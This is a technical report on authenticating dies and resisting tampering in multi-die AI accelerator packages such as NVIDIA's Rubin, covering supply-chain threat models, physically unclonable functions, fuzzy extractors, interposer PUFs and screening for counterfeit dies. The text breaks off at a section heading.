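# Authentication and tamper resistance in multi-die chip packages

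## What is inside a multi-die package, and who might tamper with it

A multi-die package is a computer chip that holds several pieces of silicon, called dies, under one lid. Each die is cut from a larger silicon wafer, and a die designed to work with others in one package is called a chiplet. The buyer treats the package as a single component, although several companies may have designed the dies and several factories may have made them. Nearly all the processors that train and run large AI models are multi-die packages. Authentication means establishing that every die in the package is genuine. Tamper resistance means making it hard to alter the dies, the wiring between them or the software that starts them, or at least to do so without leaving a trace.

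### The parts of one package

The Rubin GPU, from the American chip designer NVIDIA, began shipping in volume in the second half of 2026 and is a typical multi-die package. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of processor that does most AI computation.) Two large compute dies do the arithmetic, connected by a link NVIDIA calls NV-HBI. NVIDIA says the GPU has 336 billion transistors. Two smaller chiplets handle input and output (I/O). *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports that one connects the package to its companion CPU and the other, at the opposite end, connects it to the other GPUs in the rack. Eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the compute dies, each with twelve memory dies on top of a base die that manages the connection. The package therefore contains 2 + 2 + 8 × 13 = 108 dies.

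An interposer, a slab under the dies, carries the wiring between them. Most interposers are silicon, and they are called passive if they hold only wires or active if they also hold transistors. Notebookcheck reported before launch that Rubin would use CoWoS-L, a packaging process from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. In CoWoS-L the interposer is mostly an organic material, and the densest wiring runs through small silicon bridges embedded in it under the edges of neighbouring dies. Below the interposer, a laminated board called the substrate fans the connections out to the solder balls that attach the package to a circuit board. A two-part lid spreads the heat, and a stiffener keeps the assembly from warping.

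Makers split chips because a lithography machine can expose only a limited area at once. Each Rubin compute die, at around 800 mm², is already at that limit, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026). Splitting also saves money, since a defect ruins one die and not the whole processor, and it lets designers keep some circuits on an older, cheaper manufacturing process.

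### From design to repair

A die's designer often licenses ready-made circuit blocks from other firms. It sends the finished layout as a file to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names TSMC and Samsung as its foundries. The foundry has the complete geometry of the die and the patterns for testing it, and usually does the first tests before the wafer is cut into dies. NVIDIA buys memory separately from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung.

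A packaging company assembles the dies, memory and substrate into one package. In an announcement of 17 November, NVIDIA (2026) listed Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics as substrate makers, and TSMC, Amkor and SPIL as advanced packaging companies. The packager is the first outside company to hold all the dies at once, so it can learn more about the whole package than a foundry that makes only one of them. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet then build and test the finished products. A US licence of February 2026, which allows small sales of NVIDIA's older H200 to certain customers in China, adds another stop by requiring an inspection in the United States before the chips go on.

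After delivery, a data centre operator may have unsupervised access to the package for years. Repairs give other people access too. Rubin's servers consist of plug-in modules, and Chu and colleagues describe one that carries two Rubin packages and a CPU, so a technician with a faulty GPU presumably removes the whole module and sends it away. Replacing a single die inside a finished package requires a laboratory. Retired packages go to resellers and recyclers. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) lists recycling and testing facilities as the likely places for reverse engineering, which means reconstructing a design from the finished part.

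A threat model is a decision about which of these companies to trust, and what the others might do. Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues, in *ToSHI* (2022), surveyed the threats at three levels: the chiplet, the interposer and the finished package. For chiplets they trusted only the designer of the package and the design software. For the interposer they worked through three cases:

- If only the interposer's foundry is hostile, it can insert malicious circuits, weaken the wiring so that it fails early, or work out from the connections what the dies do.
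- If assembly and package testing are hostile too, the attacker understands the entire design, can hide changes better, and can make extra copies to sell.
- If every factory is honest and the distributor or end user is hostile, that person can image the interposer, trace its connections and have a copy made.

*AuthenTree* (2025) assumes no trusted party. Even the integrator, the company that combines the dies into a system, could copy or misuse the data used to authenticate them.

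These models describe supply chains that are not yet common. Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026), in *2.5D Root of Trust*, observe that nearly all chiplets in packages of this kind are designed by one vendor and manufactured by another. They expect a wider mix of companies, some of them untrustworthy, because outsourcing is cheaper. Rubin fits the present pattern, apart from its memory. So for a buyer of Rubin, a malicious compute die from an unknown designer is a smaller worry today than tampering during packaging or after delivery.

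Shipment volume already makes inspection difficult. 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, a Korean news report, put shipments of Nvidia's Vera Rubin at more than 1,000 racks a month, which is about 72,000 Rubin packages. The most thorough inspections destroy the part, so inspectors use them only on random samples, as Vashistha and colleagues note.

### Keys, signatures and secure boot

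Most defences use cryptographic keys, which are secret numbers. With a symmetric key, both parties hold the same number k. The sender computes a short tag from k and the message m, t = MAC(k, m), and the receiver repeats the computation and checks that the tags match. A symmetric key can also encrypt the message. Symmetric methods are fast enough for heavy traffic between dies, but anyone who extracts k from either party can impersonate both.

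A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key sk and computes s = Sign(sk, m). Anyone with the matching public key pk can run Verify(pk, m, s), which succeeds only if the message is unchanged and the signature was made with sk. A die can therefore store a public key without keeping it secret, but it must prevent an attacker from replacing the key. A certificate is a signed statement, usually from the manufacturer, that a public key belongs to a particular device.

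Firmware is the low-level software that starts and manages a chip. Makers need to update it, which also gives attackers a way to change it. Secure boot is the standard defense. When the chip powers on, it runs a short program that the factory fixed permanently in the silicon. That program loads the first piece of firmware, checks its signature against a public key also fixed at the factory, and runs the firmware only if the check succeeds. Each piece of firmware then checks the next in the same way. The chip also stores a version number that can only increase, so it can reject old releases that have valid signatures but known flaws. The hardware that holds the keys and runs the first check is called the root of trust. Nothing checks this hardware, so an attacker who controls it controls everything that depends on it.

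Attestation lets a remote verifier check what firmware a device is running. The verifier sends a fresh random number n. The device computes h, a hash of its firmware (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the firmware changes), and returns h with the signature Sign(sk, n‖h), where sk is the device's private key and ‖ means joining the two values. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate behind it, then compares h with a list of approved versions. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an earlier valid response.

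Two gaps in attestation become important when a package contains several dies. The signature shows that the responder could use the private key, but not whether that key is in the die that does the computing. The hash covers only firmware, so an altered circuit running approved firmware can produce a valid report.

### Three attackers

Counterfeiters want profit, so a fake part must pass its tests and work well enough to avoid suspicion, and the deception cannot cost more than the part sells for. Vashistha and colleagues list the usual counterfeits: used dies sold as new, dies with false markings, surplus dies that a foundry made without telling the designer, dies that failed their specification, and outright copies. Removing a used die from a package takes skill and may break it, so they expect counterfeiters to find whole used packages more tempting. Secret overproduction of complete packages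 is also unlikely, since the packager would have to procure extra dies. Splitting the chip into several dies does create one new fraud, in which a distributor supplies commercial-grade dies to a designer who ordered military-grade ones, lowering the grade of the whole package.

A supplier who hides a function in a die wants to steal information or commit sabotage, and usually does so with a hardware trojan, a malicious change to a circuit that typically stays dormant until something triggers it. Either the designer of a circuit block or the foundry can insert one. Vashistha and colleagues list device failure, theft of encryption keys and biased neural networks as possible results. The attacker doesn't have to touch the package after delivery, but the change must go undetected in testing, and the supplier has to design it before knowing exactly how the buyer will use the die.

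The owner has physical access to the finished package for as long as an attack takes, and controls the power supply, the cooling, the clock, the network and the software on the host computer. The owner can also buy ten identical packages and ruin nine of them to learn how to open the tenth. The survey describes a similar attacker, the "adversarial end user", who buys a package to exploit its weaknesses or to produce counterfeits.

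In ordinary commerce, the owner of a chip is on the defender's side. A company that buys an accelerator wants genuine dies with no hidden functions, and will cooperate with checks to verify this. Game consoles and pay-television cards are exceptions, because their makers need to stop customers from copying content. Confidential computing, which Rubin supports, is a partial exception. It protects a customer's data from the machine's operator, but makers commonly don't promise protection against elaborate physical attacks.

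In AI governance, an attack by the chip's owner is the normal case rather than the exception. A governance mechanism is a hardware-backed function that verifies or limits where or how someone uses an AI chip, and the person it limits is the owner. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* warns that export licences may carry conditions on how customers install, maintain and use its products. If a chip is to enforce or report on such conditions, its owner has both the strongest motive to defeat it and physical possession of it. The owner doesn't mind the dies being genuine, but wants a package that computes without restriction and still gives an inspector the same answers as an untampered one.

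This changes how to read the technical literature. Williams and colleagues aim to stop an attacker who has planted a malicious modification in a chiplet. A defence against that attacker can work as designed and still fail against an owner who opens the package. But an owner who wants to train a large model needs thousands of unrestricted packages, so an attack that takes a laboratory a month per package may be of little use unless it yields a key that works on all the others.

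The table shows where each attacker can act. It draws mainly on the survey by Vashistha and colleagues, but the owner's column extends their "end user" category to include someone evading a limit on use.

| Point of attack | Counterfeiter | Supplier with a hidden function | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | Sells a used, substandard or copied die as a good one | Adds a dormant circuit during design or fabrication | Swaps the die that enforces the limit, or edits its circuits with an ion beam |
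| Wire | Copies the interposer's layout to clone the package | Reads, alters or diverts traffic between other dies | Taps the link between dies, or cuts and reroutes it |
| Firmware | Copies genuine firmware onto a clone | Ships properly signed firmware with a back door | Loads old or altered firmware that skips the check |
| Power | Little to gain | Uses one die to sense a neighbour's power draw and infer its secrets | Measures power draw to extract a key, or disturbs the supply so that a check fails |
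| Package | Puts new markings on a worn package | Alters the interposer during manufacture or assembly | Opens the package, and repairs the damage if an inspector is due |

### What a single die gave for free

Designers of single-die chips could rely on what Semiconductor Engineering's *From Monolithic SoCs To Chiplets* calls a "unified silicon boundary". The article promotes Rambus security products, but its point does not depend on them. Williams and colleagues similarly write that older protections for on-chip wiring assume a single trusted party builds both the wiring and its safeguards.

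All the circuits on a single die come from the same wafer, so a buyer who confirms that one block is genuine has confirmed the rest. In a multi-die package, each die needs its own identity, and Semiconductor Engineering recommends that each one authenticate again after every reset or loss of power. Vashistha and colleagues judge the links between chiplets generally easier to probe than a bus buried between the metal layers of a die, so traffic that was once sent unencrypted may now need encryption. One designer could lock start-up and debugging access once for a single die, but a package needs a consistent policy across dies of uneven quality, and an attacker will look for the weakest die.

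A malicious chiplet can pick up the electromagnetic, thermal and power signatures of neighboring dies with a sensitivity that the survey puts orders of magnitude higher. Circuits on a single die are even closer together, but one company has usually decided which circuits sit next to each other. According to *Spying Across Chiplets* (2026), earlier research on advanced packages identified this kind of leakage as a threat but mostly did not go beyond analysis.

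Splitting a chip into chiplets also has a security benefit. A foundry that makes one chiplet never sees the routing in the interposer. Williams and colleagues count this as a defence, because the foundry cannot easily tell where a trojan would do the most harm.

For governance, though, the most serious drawback of a multi-die package is that its parts can be separated. On a single die, nobody can remove the block that enforces a rule and leave the block that does the computing. In a package, these may be two separate dies, and sharing a package does not make one depend on the other. Rubin's two compute dies can apparently operate independently, according to HWCooling. A designer who wants a compute die to stop working without the enforcement die has to build in that dependence.

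## Giving each die an identity that is hard to copy

A designer who wants one die to depend on another needs a way to tell the second die from a copy. The second die needs its own secret number, which it can use in calculations without revealing it. A serial number would not work because anyone who reads it can reuse it. The factory can write the secret number permanently into fuses, or a circuit called a physically unclonable function (PUF) can derive it at each power-up from random manufacturing variation.

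### Fuses or a fingerprint

Fuses are small links on the die that store ones and zeros. The factory can change each link once, with a pulse of current. A fused key is the same at every power-up, hot or cold, and needs no error correction. But it stays on the die when the power is off, so an attacker can take the die apart at leisure and look for it. *Synthesizable PUF Design with Library Characterization for Secure Storage in Edge Devices* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives this risk as a reason to replace stored keys with PUFs. Some chiplets also have no fuses or other non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power.

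A die's fused key can come from outside or from an on-chip random number generator, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Chiplet-Based Platforms* describes both. When keys come from outside, the factory's equipment handles all of them, and a dishonest employee could keep copies. A die that generates its own key and burns it into its own fuses avoids this, so PUFs aren't the only way to hide a key from the factory.

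A PUF's advantage is that the key doesn't exist while the die is off. It can also work on dies without fuses. Synopsys, which sells PUF circuits, says that 0.2 kB of ordinary on-chip memory is enough to identify a chiplet from the earliest moment in production. However, the designer has to deal with noise and ageing. The PUF that Lee and colleagues simulated adds at most 5.72% to the area of the encryption block it feeds. A designer can also combine the approaches. For example, Synopsys offers its PUF as a source of device secrets for Caliptra, an open-source design for a root of trust.

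### Two kinds of PUF

The SRAM PUF uses static random-access memory, the fast memory found on nearly every digital die. Each memory cell contains two inverters connected in a loop that is stable in two states, 0 and 1. When the power comes on, both inverters start to switch, and slight differences between their transistors decide which state the loop settles into. Most cells settle on the same value every time. Firmware reads the resulting pattern of 0s and 1s early in the boot process, before other software uses the memory. *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the firmware must then overwrite the pattern so that later programs can't read it. An ordinary reset often leaves the memory powered, so getting a fresh pattern takes a full power cycle.

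A delay PUF measures time instead. In the commonest type, the arbiter PUF, two signals race through N stages. The verifier sends a challenge of N bits, and each bit sets one stage so that the signals either run straight through or swap paths. An arbiter circuit at the end outputs +1 or −1, depending on which signal arrives first. With cᵢ = +1 for a straight stage and −1 for a crossed one, Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, write the response as

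r = sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N), where xᵢ = cᵢ · cᵢ₊₁ · … · c_N.

Here wᵢ is the difference in delay between the two paths at stage i. The product xᵢ accounts for the later crossings, each of which moves the leading signal onto the other path. A 64-stage PUF accepts 2⁶⁴ different challenges, so a verifier never has to repeat one. An SRAM PUF has only one pattern, and designers use it mainly to produce a key.

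Some PUFs need no change to existing chips. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) surveys 37 that run purely from software. One overclocks a GPU during matrix multiplication and uses the resulting timing errors. Responses from different GPUs differed in 55.6% of bits on average, and repeat readings from the same GPU differed in 9.9%. Others read errors in DRAM, the type of memory in HBM stacks, and many of those work while the machine is running. In principle, these DRAM PUFs might identify memory dies whose makers provided no key.

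### Enrolment and the odds of a mistake

A PUF response can't identify a die until someone has recorded which die it belongs to. That first, trusted recording is called enrolment. The factory reads the PUF, usually several times, and saves a reference response. Later, a verifier takes a new reading and counts the bits that differ from the reference. Dividing that count by the total number of bits in the response gives the fractional Hamming distance.

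Two averages of this distance describe the quality of a PUF. Uniqueness is the average distance between responses from different dies. The ideal is 50%, because two random strings differ in half their bits on average. Reliability is 100% minus the average distance between readings of the same die.

Suppose a PUF gives 256 bits with 2% noise and 46% uniqueness. A new reading of the genuine die then has about 256 × 0.02 ≈ 5 wrong bits, and a reading of another die about 256 × 0.46 ≈ 118. The verifier accepts any reading with at most 40 wrong bits. If each bit is wrong independently and with the same probability p, the number of wrong bits follows a binomial distribution:

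P(k wrong bits) = C(256, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)²⁵⁶⁻ᵏ.

Adding up the terms above 40 with p = 0.02 gives the probability of rejecting a genuine die. Adding up the terms from 0 to 40 with p = 0.46 gives the probability of accepting a different one. The table shows the same calculation for a PUF with 13% noise.

| Noise | Most wrong bits allowed | Genuine die rejected | Different die accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
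| 2% | 40 | 2 × 10⁻²⁴ | 7 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| 13% | 40 | 9% | 7 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| 13% | 70 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

So the noisier PUF is still usable provided the verifier raises the threshold, but cruder imitations can then pass. A forger has to predict about 84% of the bits with a threshold of 40, but only 73% with a threshold of 70.

The tiny probabilities depend heavily on the independence assumption, but heat shifts many cells at once, and a shared layout can bias the same bit on every die. It also makes a large difference if some pairs of dies are more alike than others. If two particular dies differed in 32% of their bits instead of 46%, the chance of accepting one as the other, at a threshold of 40, would rise by a factor of more than 10¹⁵, from 7 × 10⁻²⁵ to about 2 × 10⁻⁹, though that would still be fine for most purposes.

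Measured noise is usually above 2%. Zeinzinger and colleagues tested the SRAM in 28 microcontrollers of two closely related models. Average noise was around 4% at 25 °C, the temperature at which they recorded the reference during enrolment, and between 5.3% and 7.7% at 10 °C and 50 °C. The noisiest reading had 11.4%. Noise depended on the difference from the enrolment temperature rather than on the temperature itself.

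Ageing adds more noise to a memory's start-up pattern. Masoumian, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Analysis of Aging Impact on SRAM PUFs for Advanced FinFET*, kept 14 nm memories on two commercial boards at 75 °C for 18 weeks, which they equate to about half a year of normal use. Noise started at 4% to 6% and stayed below 13%. Extending the trend in a straight line, they project an increase of at least 36 percentage points over three years, which would make a die differ from its own reference almost as much as from another die's. That seems too pessimistic, since in their own simulation of about three years the share of cells needing correction reached only 17.5%. The remedy is to store the inverse of the start-up pattern in the memory while the die runs, so that ageing strengthens each cell's tendency to start up the same way. This cut the share of cells needing correction to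 4.5% in the simulation, and on the real boards the noise fell over time.

### From a noisy response to a certified key

A verifier can accept a response with 40 wrong bits, but a cryptographic key must be exact. A fuzzy extractor derives an exact key from the noisy response. At enrolment, it combines the response with a codeword from an error-correcting code, saves the result as helper data, and discards the response. At each later power-up, it uses the helper data and a new reading to recover the original response, then hashes that response to get the key.

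The simplest code repeats each secret bit five times. Suppose the secret bit is 1, so the codeword is 11111, and five memory cells start up as 01101. The helper data is the exclusive-or of the two (1 where they differ, 0 where they agree), which is 10010. At the next start-up, the third cell flips, so the reading is 01001. The exclusive-or of this reading and the helper data is 11011, and a majority vote recovers the secret bit, 1.

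Helper data doesn't have to be secret, so a die without non-volatile memory can keep it elsewhere in the package. However, in this example it reveals which of the five cells agree with each other, so they contribute at most one secret bit. It reveals more if the cells are more likely to hold 1 than 0. An attacker who can alter the helper data may also learn something from whether the key still works. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (Karimian, 2026) explains that, in general, tolerating more errors can mean more helper data and more leakage, while keeping only the most stable bits can shorten the key.

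Five repetitions are not enough in practice. With 2% noise, a 256-bit key would be wrong about one time in fifty, and with 13% noise it would almost always be wrong. Commercial designs use more cells and better codes. Synopsys' *SRAM PUF* puts the memory needed for a 256-bit key at about 1 kB, or roughly 32 cells per key bit.

Designers can also discard unreliable cells before applying any code. Kudva, Sinangil and Tell, researchers at NVIDIA, push each cell slightly off balance and reject those whose output changes. Their 2024 designs in a 5 nm process cut the error rate by factors of 23 and 39. Lee and colleagues cite a 28 nm arbiter PUF from 2025 that uses similar masking and reaches an error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per bit. These dedicated circuits are far more stable than ordinary memory, so PUFs in general need not be as noisy as those in the microcontroller and 14 nm tests.

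Once the die can reproduce a key exactly, it can derive a private key and the matching public key from it. The maker issues a certificate for the public key, and the die can then prove its identity by signing a fresh random number, as in attestation. SPDM, a standard message exchange, includes this signing step. A verifier needs only the maker's public key, not a database of PUF responses, and the procedure is the same for the verifier whether the secret came from a fuse or a PUF.

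If a packaging company enrols a counterfeit die, the certificate gives that die a valid identity. Semiconductor Engineering notes that having an identity is different from being trusted. Someone still has to decide which makers to accept and which certificates to revoke.

*Chip-processing method could assist cryptography schemes to keep data secure* (MIT News, February 2026) describes a pair of chips with a shared fingerprint, which removes the need for the enrolment record. MIT researchers connected transistors on either side of the line between two neighbouring chips on a wafer, stressed them until some broke down at random, and then cut the chips apart, leaving each with a matching half of the pattern. According to All About Circuits, the 65 nm prototypes matched in 98.4% of bits and had a native error rate of 0.4%. The paired chips can authenticate each other without a third party, but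 they must be made side by side on one wafer, so a compute die can't be paired this way with a security die from another factory.

### A PUF in the interposer's wiring

A key inside a die identifies only that die, not the wires around it. *InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) proposes putting a delay PUF into the interposer, so that one mechanism covers both the dies and the connections between them. The design needs a reconfigurable interposer, in which small switches at the crossings of a grid of wires steer the signals. Such interposers are still mainly a research subject. An ordinary passive interposer has no switches, so a package like Rubin could not use the scheme without a different interposer.

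The PUF races signals along two neighbouring routes through the grid, and an arbiter at the edge outputs one bit per race. The researchers estimate that a 16 × 16 grid, with 40 to 80 pairs of routes in 8 arrangements each, would yield 320 to 640 bits, of which 60% to 80% would remain after the controller discards the unstable ones. The goal is 256 stable bits, but the low end of both ranges would give only 192. The controller hashes the stable bits into a number R*, the interposer's fingerprint.

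At enrolment, each chiplet links its own identity to that fingerprint by computing

G = SHA256(ID ‖ SIG ‖ R* ‖ tag),

where ID is its identifier, SIG is a signature or secret from its vendor and the tag marks the enrolment. The interposer stores G. To authenticate the chiplet later, the two carry out a multi-party computation, a cryptographic procedure that computes a result from two private inputs without revealing either to the other side. It recomputes G and tells the interposer only whether the values match, along with a one-time token for the session. A substitute chiplet that lacks the original ID and SIG fails, and so does a genuine chiplet moved to another interposer. The race takes about 2 nanoseconds, the hash under 32, and the joint computation 5 to 30 microseconds.

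The interposer can also check its own routes, because a crossed switch delays a signal more than a straight one. The controller first sets every stage on routes A and B to crossed and races a signal down each. If A wins, the controller switches stages on B to straight until B wins consistently. The number of stages switched, Z*, measures the difference in delay between the two routes. Unaltered routes should give similar values, so a route with extra delay, perhaps from an inserted circuit or a detour, stands out from the average. The controller stores the values at enrolment and measures them again in the field, which could also expose a trojan that was dormant at first. Because Z* moves in whole stages, a very light tap on a wire might go undetected. Tashdid and colleagues give no figures for how often the check catches an altered route.

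The hardware is small. The researchers synthesised the circuits with a 14 nm cell library and compared them with five open-source chip designs:

- The routing and PUF take up 790 to 868 µm², or 0.05% to 0.23% of each design's area.
- They use about 0.01 mW, or 0.005% to 0.072% of its power.
- Each chiplet also needs a hashing block of about 7,000 µm², which adds 0.48% to 2.02% to its area and 0.13% to 1.83% to its power.

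The total for 32 chiplets is 0.25 mm², about 0.03% of one 800 mm² Rubin compute die, so silicon area is not the obstacle.

There is much less evidence for the PUF itself. The reported reliability of 98.2% and uniqueness of 46.5% come from five simulated chips, and nobody has yet built one. The simulation models heat and voltage changes as occasional random bit flips, so the reliability figure partly reflects the flip rate the researchers chose. The uniqueness figure has a standard deviation of 7.3 percentage points. If that is the spread between pairs of chips, a pair two standard deviations below the average would differ in only 32% of its bits, as in the earlier example. A single wrong bit also changes the hash, so if 1.9% of the 256 bits still flipped after filtering, R* would be correct less than 1% of the time. The scheme therefore depends on repeated voting, filtering and optional helper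 data to remove nearly all the noise before hashing.

InterPUF assumes that enrolment happens in a trusted environment, although it takes place at the packaging company, on test equipment supervised by a hardware security module (a device that protects cryptographic keys). Chiplets that are malicious by design are out of scope, so a chiplet with a functional trojan and a genuine identity would pass authentication.

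### How these identities fail

Delay PUFs have often failed to resist machine-learning attacks. A 64-stage arbiter PUF has an enormous number of possible challenges, but its behaviour depends on just 64 delay differences. An attacker who collects enough challenges and responses can estimate those differences and predict the remaining responses. Designers responded with more complicated circuits, such as the XOR PUF, which XORs the outputs of several arbiter PUFs. Fei and colleagues report that researchers broke the 2018 Interpose PUF in 2020 and the 2020 heterogeneous feed-forward PUF in 2024. Designs that passed standard randomness tests also turned out to be predictable. Fei and colleagues propose calculating how much an attacker could infer from the observed challenge-response pairs with any learning algorithm.

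Tashdid and colleagues tested InterPUF against a learning attack. A logistic regression trained on 8,000 challenge–response pairs predicted new responses with 46.7% accuracy, no better than guessing. This is a weak test because plain logistic regression fits a single weighted sum, while the simulated PUF combines at least four. Fei and colleagues report that deep learning has modelled XOR PUFs that combine six. InterPUF's better defence is that it releases only hashed responses. Limiting the number of queries also helps. An owner who can probe the circuit before the hash would get around both measures.

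SRAM PUFs resist this kind of modelling because each cell is nearly independent of its neighbours, but physical attacks can clone them with enough effort. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) used a focused ion beam, a laboratory instrument that can cut circuits on a die, to edit a second chip until it gave exactly the same response as the original. Their PUF was a proof of concept, not a commercial product. Slides for *Invasive PUF Analysis*, by Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues (2013), describe the clone's memory as fully functional. Oren, Sadeghi and Wachsmann (2013) cloned SRAM PUFs without opening the chip, by exploiting the way memory contents fade when power is lost. They tested two implementations in 65 nm chips.

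An attacker who only wants the key does not need to build a clone, because the start-up pattern sits in memory after power-on and the derived key sits in registers while the die uses it. *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions* (2014) shows a laser-made image of the full PUF response of a 180 nm microcontroller. It also reports that an attacker can remove up to 99% of a die's thickness without changing the response. The stability that makes an SRAM PUF reliable across temperatures also makes it a poor tamper detector. The paper concludes that against an attacker willing to open the chip, the PUF adds "only a layer of obfuscation". *Feasibly clonable functions* (2013) likewise rates SRAM PUFs as only marginally better than conventional key storage.

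Synopsys replies that specialist laboratories have attacked its SRAM PUF with electron microscopes, lasers, ion beams and probes, and that all of them failed. Synopsys sells the PUF and gives no details of the tests. Still, the published attacks are more than a decade old, and the 180 nm chip had far larger features than a current accelerator, so they don't show what an attack on a 3 nm die would cost. Newer designs also react to attack, and Lee and colleagues cite a 3 nm PUF from 2024 that can destroy itself. Helfmeier and colleagues prefer PUFs that depend on the whole device being intact, such as those built into a protective coating.

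A PUF protects best against an attack on a die that is switched off, but the owner of an AI accelerator can keep it switched on for as long as an attack takes. For governance, a PUF's advantage over a fused key may therefore be small. Having a different key on every die matters more, because each extraction then yields only one identity. However, someone who stole the maker's signing key could certify any number of fakes.

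## Finding counterfeit, recycled and swapped dies before assembly

A certificate can link a die to its maker, but a genuine die may still have spent three years in a data centre or failed its tests at the factory. The packaging company has to find such dies by inspection, preferably before bonding them to the interposer.

### How bad dies reach the packager

The standard names for the counterfeits introduced earlier are recycled (used), remarked, overproduced (surplus), out-of-specification and cloned (copied). Remarking is easier with a bare die, which has no lid and no printed part number. Instead of replacing the printing, as on a packaged chip, the forger mostly needs to change the tray's label and accompanying documents.

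Substituted dies are genuine dies of the wrong type, such as an older revision or a lower grade. The swap can happen at a distributor, or at the packaging company after the correct die has passed inspection.

*SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology* (Bernstein, Kane and Lantman, 2018) uses "counterfeit" only for parts that the original manufacturer made, and "clone" for parts that it did not. The distinction is useful to an inspector because recycled, overproduced and out-of-specification dies have the correct circuits. Comparing them with the design reveals nothing wrong, so the inspector has to learn about their history instead.

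Rejected parts do get back into circulation. In Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market*, Nitza Basoco of Teradyne, which makes chip-testing equipment, described a case from a previous employer. Customers were returning faulty devices, and a long investigation found that the devices had failed testing somewhere in the supply chain. Someone had picked them up and sold them anyway. Surplus and rejected compute dies also pose a problem for AI governance, because a regulator who relies on the designer's sales records would not know they exist.

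### Why one bad die matters

Suppose a package holds 12 dies, and each has a 0.1% chance of being bad, independently of the others. The package is good only if all 12 are good, so the chance of a bad package is

1 − 0.999¹² ≈ 1.2%.

Rubin has 12 parts side by side on its interposer, counting each memory stack as one part. At 72,000 packages a month, a 1.2% failure rate would mean about 860 bad packages. If the memory dies were not screened before stacking, all 108 dies would have to be counted separately, and the rate would rise to about 10%. Bad dies tend to arrive in batches, which would concentrate them in fewer packages.

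A packager generally cannot remove a bonded die without risking the rest, so one bad die in a twelve-die package can waste eleven good ones. A "known good die" is one that has passed enough tests to go into a package. Vashistha and colleagues warn that out-of-specification chiplets can be difficult to detect in the finished package, so testing at that stage is not a reliable substitute for testing the dies before assembly.

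### Records and identities

The table lists the checks roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The entries follow from how each check works, not from measured detection rates.

| Check | Can catch | Usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Custody records and wafer maps | Dies with no recorded origin, rejects, some overproduction | A swap that leaves the records unchanged, false entries by the foundry |
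| Electronic identity | Substituted dies, rejects, duplicate numbers | Used dies, a carefully copied number |
| Electrical test | Out-of-specification dies, false grades, crude clones | Overproduced dies, good clones, lightly used dies |
| Ageing sensor | Recycled dies | Any die that nobody has used |
| X-ray and acoustic imaging | Damage from removal, dies with the wrong dimensions or connections | Overproduced and out-of-specification dies |
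| Destructive sampling | Clones and substitutes with a different layout | Overproduced dies, any bad die outside the sample |

A wafer map records each die's position on its wafer and its test result. UTAC's *Unit Level Traceability for Automotive Semiconductors* (2023) describes how an assembly company can keep each die traceable to that record after packaging. UTAC engraves a barcode on the substrate with a laser. When a machine transfers a die from the wafer to the substrate, the system stores the die's wafer coordinates together with its substrate coordinates. Later machines read the barcode and add data from their own steps. A code on the outside of the package keeps it traceable after shipment.

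These records describe where a die should be. If someone swaps two dies of the same size in a tray, the recorded coordinates stay the same. The record also depends on everyone who handled the die. Bernstein and colleagues cite a Joint Strike Fighter component that changes hands 15 times before installation, and they concluded in 2018 that global supply chains had made chain of custody unworkable.

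The industry is nevertheless trying to make traceability work. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop with chip buyers, including Google and Microsoft, and makers, including AMD, Intel and Micron. *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026) reports broad agreement that the problem is too large for any one company. But few participants wanted to replace their internal systems with a universal one, many were reluctant to share proprietary data, and they did not agree on who should pay. Packages with chiplets from several vendors made the problem more urgent, since the buyer has to check a whole network of suppliers. The cloud companies and chipmakers gave themselves six months to agree on a minimum set of data. As of May, NIST planned to start on a prototype within a couple of months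 and probably hold a progress workshop in spring 2027.

Cryptography can make a custody record harder to falsify. Samuel (2026), in *Why Does Every Chiplet Supply Chain Need a Chain of Custody?*, argues that a chiplet should leave the factory locked, so that only an authenticated new owner can install keys or firmware. Samuel writes for Cadence, which sells the necessary circuits, and gives no data on how well the lock works. The lock would make a stolen or diverted die less useful but would not show whether a die is worn or substandard.

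An electronic chip ID is a number stored in the die's memory. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Untrusted Analog Components Add Risks For Critical Infrastructure*, it typically contains the manufacturing lot, the wafer, the die's coordinates and the version of the test program. The packager can look up those coordinates on the wafer map to see whether the die was a reject. A counterfeiter can copy the number, so the article describes such IDs as inadequate for security. Someone keeping a central register could spot two dies with the same number, but only after seeing both. A PUF or a secret key makes copying harder but doesn't reveal recycling, because a recycled die still has its genuine key.

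Reading an electronic ID from a bare die requires powering the die through test probes. Optical marks can be read without power or probes. Digitho, a marking company, prints a different square code on each die by exposing the wafer a second time during an ordinary lithography step. The machine that places the dies can then read the code with a camera. After assembly, an inspector may still be able to read it with infrared or X-rays, unless an opaque layer blocks them.

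Michael Kozicki of Arizona State University and the company Densec ID described a temporary alternative for chiplets, a patterned dot printed in removable acrylic that hot water washes off just before assembly. The dot can protect a die on its way to the packager but can't help anyone examine the finished package.

### Electrical tests and signs of age

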